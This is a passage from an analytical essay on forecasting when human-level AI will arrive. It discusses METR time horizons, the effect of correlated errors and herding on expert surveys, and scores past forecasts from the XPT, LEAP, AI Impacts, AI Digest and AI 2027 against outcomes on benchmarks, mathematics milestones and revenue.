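METR measures AI on a sample of tasks, and Acemoglu estimates growth by counting the tasks AI can do. The definition of HLMI also treats work as a collection of tasks. All three are most useful if jobs are little more than the tasks researchers can list.

The 56-year gap between HLMI and FAOL suggests that many AI researchers doubt this, unless they misread the questions. Direct evidence also comes from a trial, described by Sarma and colleagues, in which METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use early-2025 AI tools. With AI, the programmers took 19% longer, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and METR has since measured a small speed-up. Still, the trial showed that a model can do well on programming tests without helping people who know their project thoroughly.

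Tests may also fail to measure ability at the tasks they contain. When researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time. It may have seen the questions during training.

If jobs are more than lists of tasks, time horizons will make automation look closer than it is, and the FAOL date of 2098 deserves more weight than the HLMI date of 2042. The premise could also fail in a way that makes automation look too distant. Companies may reorganise work so that some tasks become unnecessary, as when email replaced carrying memos between offices. AI could then replace an occupation without learning everything its members used to do.

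### Trends and missing discoveries

The AI Futures Project and Alexander both assume that recent trends will continue. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, think that today's methods will fall short of human-level intelligence. Sarma and colleagues summarise his argument that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. They also cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032, although AI-generated text may replace some of it.

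In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 26.2% said current methods might be enough and 19.4% said they are enough. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years. At least 19 of the 103 respondents must therefore have said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery and also chosen one of these early dates. Some of them may expect the discovery very soon, and others may not have noticed the tension between their two answers.

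A trend gives little guidance on when a discovery will happen. If the missing discovery has a 5% chance of being made each year, the median wait is about 13 and a half years, however steep METR's chart is. At 20% a year, the median wait is about three years. People who agree that a discovery is necessary can therefore still disagree by a decade about the date.

Progress could also be faster than a steady trend implies. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 60% of respondents said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half had been faster. Grace and colleagues did not account for this acceleration when they extrapolated past progress and got 19 years to human level, so their estimate is too long if the acceleration continues.

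### One threshold or many

A single date for human-level AI is most informative if AI's abilities reach human level at about the same time, but so far they haven't. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group that Sarma and colleagues describe, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but much worse work on tasks outside them. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier.

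Some critics conclude that forecasting AGI makes no sense. Sarma and colleagues answer that a milestone defined as doing all tasks at expert level is still coherent, since a system meets it when its weakest ability reaches that level. But they concede that uneven abilities make progress hard to interpret, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it.

Average scores don't solve this problem. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. If the areas count equally, a system that was perfect in nine but had no long-term memory would score 90% and still be unable to do most jobs.

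How much uneven progress delays a milestone depends on whether the required abilities arrive together. Suppose HLMI requires ten abilities, each with a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. HLMI then has a 90% chance of arriving by that date if all ten depend on the same advance, but only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) if they are independent. Uneven progress affects looser milestones less, because a system can do "most" valuable work while lacking some abilities.

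### Why more experts don't remove a shared error

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only when some people are too early and others too late. If everyone relies on the same false premise, their errors point the same way. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors. For n people, the average contains n variance terms of σ² and n(n − 1) covariance terms of ρσ², all divided by n². Its variance is

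σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

As n grows, the first part shrinks toward zero, leaving ρσ². The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents, so with an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the expression in brackets is 0.7/1,580 + 0.3, or about 0.3004. The average is therefore only about as accurate as the average of three or four people with independent errors (1/0.3004 is about 3.3). The table assumes that one person's date is typically wrong by 20 years.

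| People asked | Typical error of the average, if errors are independent | Typical error, if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 6.3 years | 12.2 years |
| 100 | 2.0 years | 11.1 years |
| 1,580 | 0.5 years | 11.0 years |

Nobody knows the true correlation, because measuring it would take many forecasts with known outcomes. But even a correlation as small as 0.05 would make the typical error for 1,580 people 4.5 years, nine times as large as with independent errors.

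Comparing the answers doesn't reveal an error they all share, because the error shifts them together. Wide disagreement, like that among LEAP's members, therefore doesn't show that the average is free of shared error. AI Impacts' confidence band doesn't account for shared error either, because every sample drawn from the same respondents contains it.

Asking a different kind of expert reduces error more than asking more of the same kind. Suppose half of the 1,580 people were replaced by a group whose errors correlate with each other at 0.3 but not with those of the remaining half. The typical error would fall from 11 years to under 8. Researchers at AI laboratories and universities may partly fit this description, since Field and colleagues found that they disagree about explosive growth. But they read many of the same papers, so their errors are probably related. Sarma and colleagues recommend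 including econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

### Common evidence and herding

METR's time horizons now influence a large share of forecasts. The AI Futures Project builds on them. Alexander uses them for his own dates, cites the project's models, and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027*. Anyone who counts METR, the project and Alexander as three independent confirmations of short timelines is partly counting the same measurements three times.

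Forecasters in LEAP gave similar answers to one question without much independent evidence. In April and May 2026, they forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, starting from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth that the experts and superforecasters expected by December had appeared within three weeks of the survey's launch. Their agreement probably came largely from the shared baseline.

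Mistakes can spread through summaries as well. Sarma and colleagues write in their review that FAOL requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. Readers who rely on the review will wrongly attribute FAOL's late forecast date to slow adoption. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and people checked it. Other organisations that use the same models to write summaries may repeat its errors.

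Herding occurs when forecasters move towards a published number. This is often sensible, since the number may reflect evidence they lack. But suppose ten people would on average have said 2050, and each moves halfway towards a well-known forecast of 2035. Their average becomes 2042 or 2043, and the spread of their answers halves. Both changes come from all ten giving weight to one forecast, but to a reader they look like ten people independently moving closer to an early date.

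Organisers can limit herding by collecting answers before showing respondents anyone else's, as the XPT did in its first stage. This doesn't help if respondents have already read the published dates. Organisers could ask them which forecasts they had seen and what they would have said without them, which would give at least a rough idea of how much the answers depend on each other.

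## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the only way to find an error that all the forecasters share. Enough questions now have known outcomes for a first check, though most of them concern test scores a year or two after the forecast.

### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ended just before ChatGPT launched. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what then happened in four questions about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

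| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But better language models raised all four results, so the outcomes were closer to one big surprise than to four. *AI forecasting two years in*, an earlier check of forecasts for MATH and MMLU, was more favorable to experts. Its author became somewhat more optimistic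 that they could forecast accurately, given a little training and the right incentives.

On the questions that had closed, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Both groups also greatly underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts by more. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or they may just have been enthusiastic about their own subject.

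Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

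The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the resolved questions would help show whose views on distant risks to trust, but they found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

### Benchmark forecasts since 2025

LEAP's best-known forecasting miss concerns the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards.

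This miss is smaller than it looks. A reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that, when the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added two to the problems that some model had already solved. The question also counts the best score on any set of problems, and the sets change over time, so one unusually easy set can raise the final answer and a later, harder set can't lower it.

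Benjamin Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, writes in his October 2026 comparison that AI reached 53% on this benchmark by the end of 2025. The institute's 33% is the safer figure for that date, since the institute runs the question and published its figure soon afterwards. Todd's figure may come from a later model or a different set of problems. Both scores are well above the forecast.

His account of METR's time horizons also needs correcting. He writes that most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. In LEAP's spring survey, only the public's median was three hours. Claude Mythos Preview passed that but fell slightly short of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months left in the year. This is good evidence that the panel was too cautious, but it did not yet prove the experts and superforecasters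 wrong.

The third benchmark is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Todd joined the panel, he forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He describes these forecasts as more bullish than most. By his account, AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. If both scores cover comparable problems, AI passed his first forecast a year early and almost reached the second more than three years early.

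However, another group had forecast the 2025 score almost exactly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| | When forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
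| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

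These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were an unusual group, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their forecasts contradict the claim that almost everybody underestimated the pace of progress, but they don't show that researchers in general were right.

Timing also helped the forecasters. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this result exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the announcement, a few weeks after the others, gave much higher forecasts.

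Todd's explanation for his own misses probably applies to other forecasters. He had treated a rise in a score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two percentage points, when it was a doubling, comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds points to a low score will expect slow progress for years, while one who multiplies will expect the score to rise quickly, at least until it approaches 100%.

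LEAP's members seem to be learning from these results. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

### Tasks from the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked about narrow tasks since 2016, so its forecasts can be checked over a longer period. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast put a 50% chance on AI being able to do each of six tasks. The 2016 dates come from waiting times published by Grace and colleagues, and the dates for the two mathematics research tasks come from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

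| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune a language model | Not asked | By 2028 | Feasible by the end of 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments | Not asked | By 2028 | Probably feasible |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Not achieved by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Before 2040 | Very probably feasible by 2026 |
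| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | Not asked | 2050 | Claimed in September 2026 |

There is good evidence that AI has met the fine-tuning milestone. RE-Bench includes a fine-tuning task, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system scored above the human experts' level on the benchmark as a whole. The AI Impacts milestone is easier, requiring only some improvement on a chosen test. The payment site milestone is less certain because its definition includes secure payment integration. A model can build a working shop with a security flaw that no one finds until much later, so a demonstration alone wouldn't show that the milestone had been met.

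The 2016 forecast put the Putnam milestone more than twenty years too late, judging by the olympiad result and the research mathematics of 2026. Putnam problems have known solutions, and students solve them in a few hours. The forecast for proving publishable theorems is harder to judge, because AI Impacts asked about a system that does this "routinely and autonomously" and also thinks of the theorems. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, but people had posed those problems.

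For the long-unsolved problem, Todd cites the December 2024 survey, which gave a date of about 2054. That was four years later than in the 2023 survey, while the HLMI date moved five years earlier, to 2042. The gap between the two dates, which are hard to reconcile, therefore grew from three years to twelve. Todd writes that researchers thought AI wouldn't solve the problem before 2054, which overstates their confidence. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. The solution was therefore surprising under that forecast, though the forecast hadn't ruled it out.

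In 2016, researchers gave robots an even chance of folding laundry by about 2022. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Asterisk's 2023 review of the 2016 forecasts, lists that task as not yet achieved, along with the video game *Angry Birds*, which the researchers had forecast for 2019. But AI learned to write good school essays in 2022, about four years earlier than forecast. Across all 32 tasks, the review judged the experts' expected pace of progress to be "just right".

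Grace and colleagues compared researchers' forecasts for 18 tasks across the surveys and found that 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 tasks moved earlier, but only by a year on average.

Two features of the surveys complicate scoring their forecasts. The fitted curves begin on the day of the survey, so even a task that AI can already do gets a future date. AI Impacts also kept old tasks on the list whether or not it thought AI had mastered them. A late date for an easy task may therefore reflect the survey method.

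The definition of "feasible" causes a bigger problem. A task can count as feasible even if no laboratory attempts it, so outsiders can prove that a forecast was too late much more easily than that it was too early. If AI does something decades before the forecast date, the forecast was clearly too late. But if the date for a laundry robot passes and nobody has built one, a defender of the forecast can always say that a determined laboratory could have.

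### *AI 2027* and the laboratory leaders

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted very fast progress month by month, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts. In its own gradings, the AI Futures Project first put the actual pace of events at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70–90% from the project's August update.

At 75% of the pace, an event that the scenario places two years after its start arrives eight months late. At 65%, it arrives 13 months late. This is a good result for a forecast that many people considered wild, though the authors chose which predictions to grade and how to average them. The average also hides variation between predictions. Revenue, for example, was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about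 $65 billion.

Falling behind the scenario doesn't necessarily mean its authors' beliefs were wrong. Todd notes that it described the course of events they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. A milestone can be late by more years than it can be early, so forecasters like these should expect it to arrive after their most likely date more often than not.

Predictions by heads of AI companies are harder to grade because they seldom specify exactly what would count as correct. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Sam Altman's prediction that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon", which sets no deadline. Dario Amodei was more specific in March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, that was not true of the software industry. Anthropic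 reported passing 90% for its own code as of November 2026, 20 months after he spoke, and its engineers probably use AI more than most.

Demis Hassabis did better when he said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A solution did appear in September 2026, but it came from OpenAI. His timing was nearly perfect for AI in general, although the forecast seems to have failed for his own company.

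Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders said would take six months took between six and 18. Amodei's prediction falls slightly outside that range. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, AGI predicted in three years could take nine, so being "slightly too optimistic" could mean being wrong by six years. Nobody knows whether the ratio does apply, because most of the dates these leaders forecast for AGI haven't arrived yet.

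### Why early arrivals are counted first

Well-calibrated forecasts can look much too slow to someone who checks only the milestones that have already arrived. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within 20, and those probabilities are exactly right. After five years, about ten milestones will have arrived, all at least 15 years before their median dates. The other 90 can't yet count as late, because their median dates are still 15 years away.

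The remedy is to count the outcomes for all the tasks. In this example the forecasters expected ten arrivals, and ten happened. If 30 had happened, their forecasts would have been too late. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. If they were well calibrated, more than ten of those 20 should now be feasible, along with a few of the other 12. This count would be more informative than the Putnam or laundry result alone. Judges would still have to decide what "feasible" means, and the 32 tasks amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests because one improvement in language models can make many of them feasible at once.

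Todd's comparison has the same weakness in a milder form. He published it in late October 2026, and several of the forecasts he discusses are for the end of 2026 or for 2030. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI exceeds it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline, so a comparison made in October finds more of the forecasts that were too low. Todd acknowledges that his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

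This doesn't explain the whole pattern. The XPT's organisers wrote their questions and deadlines in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and AI still beat the forecasts on all four benchmarks. LEAP's panel also made its forecasts before the results were known. There is strong evidence that most experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress from 2022 to 2026. The evidence is much weaker on the size of the error, and weaker still on milestones that no benchmark measures.

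### Test scores and the economy

Benchmark questions can also be resolved sooner than most others. A laboratory can announce a benchmark score on the day it releases a model, but economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 can't be checked until 2030. The forecasts checked so far are therefore mostly about benchmarks, the kind of question on which AI has done best.

The available results from outside the laboratory are mixed. According to Todd, most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. AI Digest's respondents expected far more public concern about technology than there was, and some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses to cause it. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long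 timelines predict.

The revenue forecasts are the main evidence against that summary. AI Digest's respondents expected the three companies' revenue to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but that explains little of the error. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure would still have given a forecast of $19.2 billion. Superforecasters also guessed too low for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by December, but Todd reports that the two had reached $100 billion by July.

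Companies wouldn't pay such sums for something useless, so adoption has been faster than forecast in at least this sense. But $100 billion is small next to an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and a few heavy users, such as software companies, can account for much of it. Revenue can therefore grow fast while national statistics stay unchanged.

Comparing only the predicted and actual levels of AI use at work can be misleading. Todd writes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true share was 5.7%. If he means LEAP's question about work hours, the panel started from a baseline of 2% that was later revised to 4.1%. The forecasters expected use to double, but it rose by about 40% from the revised baseline. They therefore overestimated growth, and their forecast of the level was too low because the original baseline was wrong.

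A good record of forecasting benchmarks also does not show whose HLMI forecasts to trust. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the 2025 results about equally well. Both groups could extrapolate test scores, but they disagreed about what would happen once the scores were high, and evidence on that is only beginning to arrive. The next large batch of XPT questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Others concern employment and spending on computer research, where a change would show up in official statistics.
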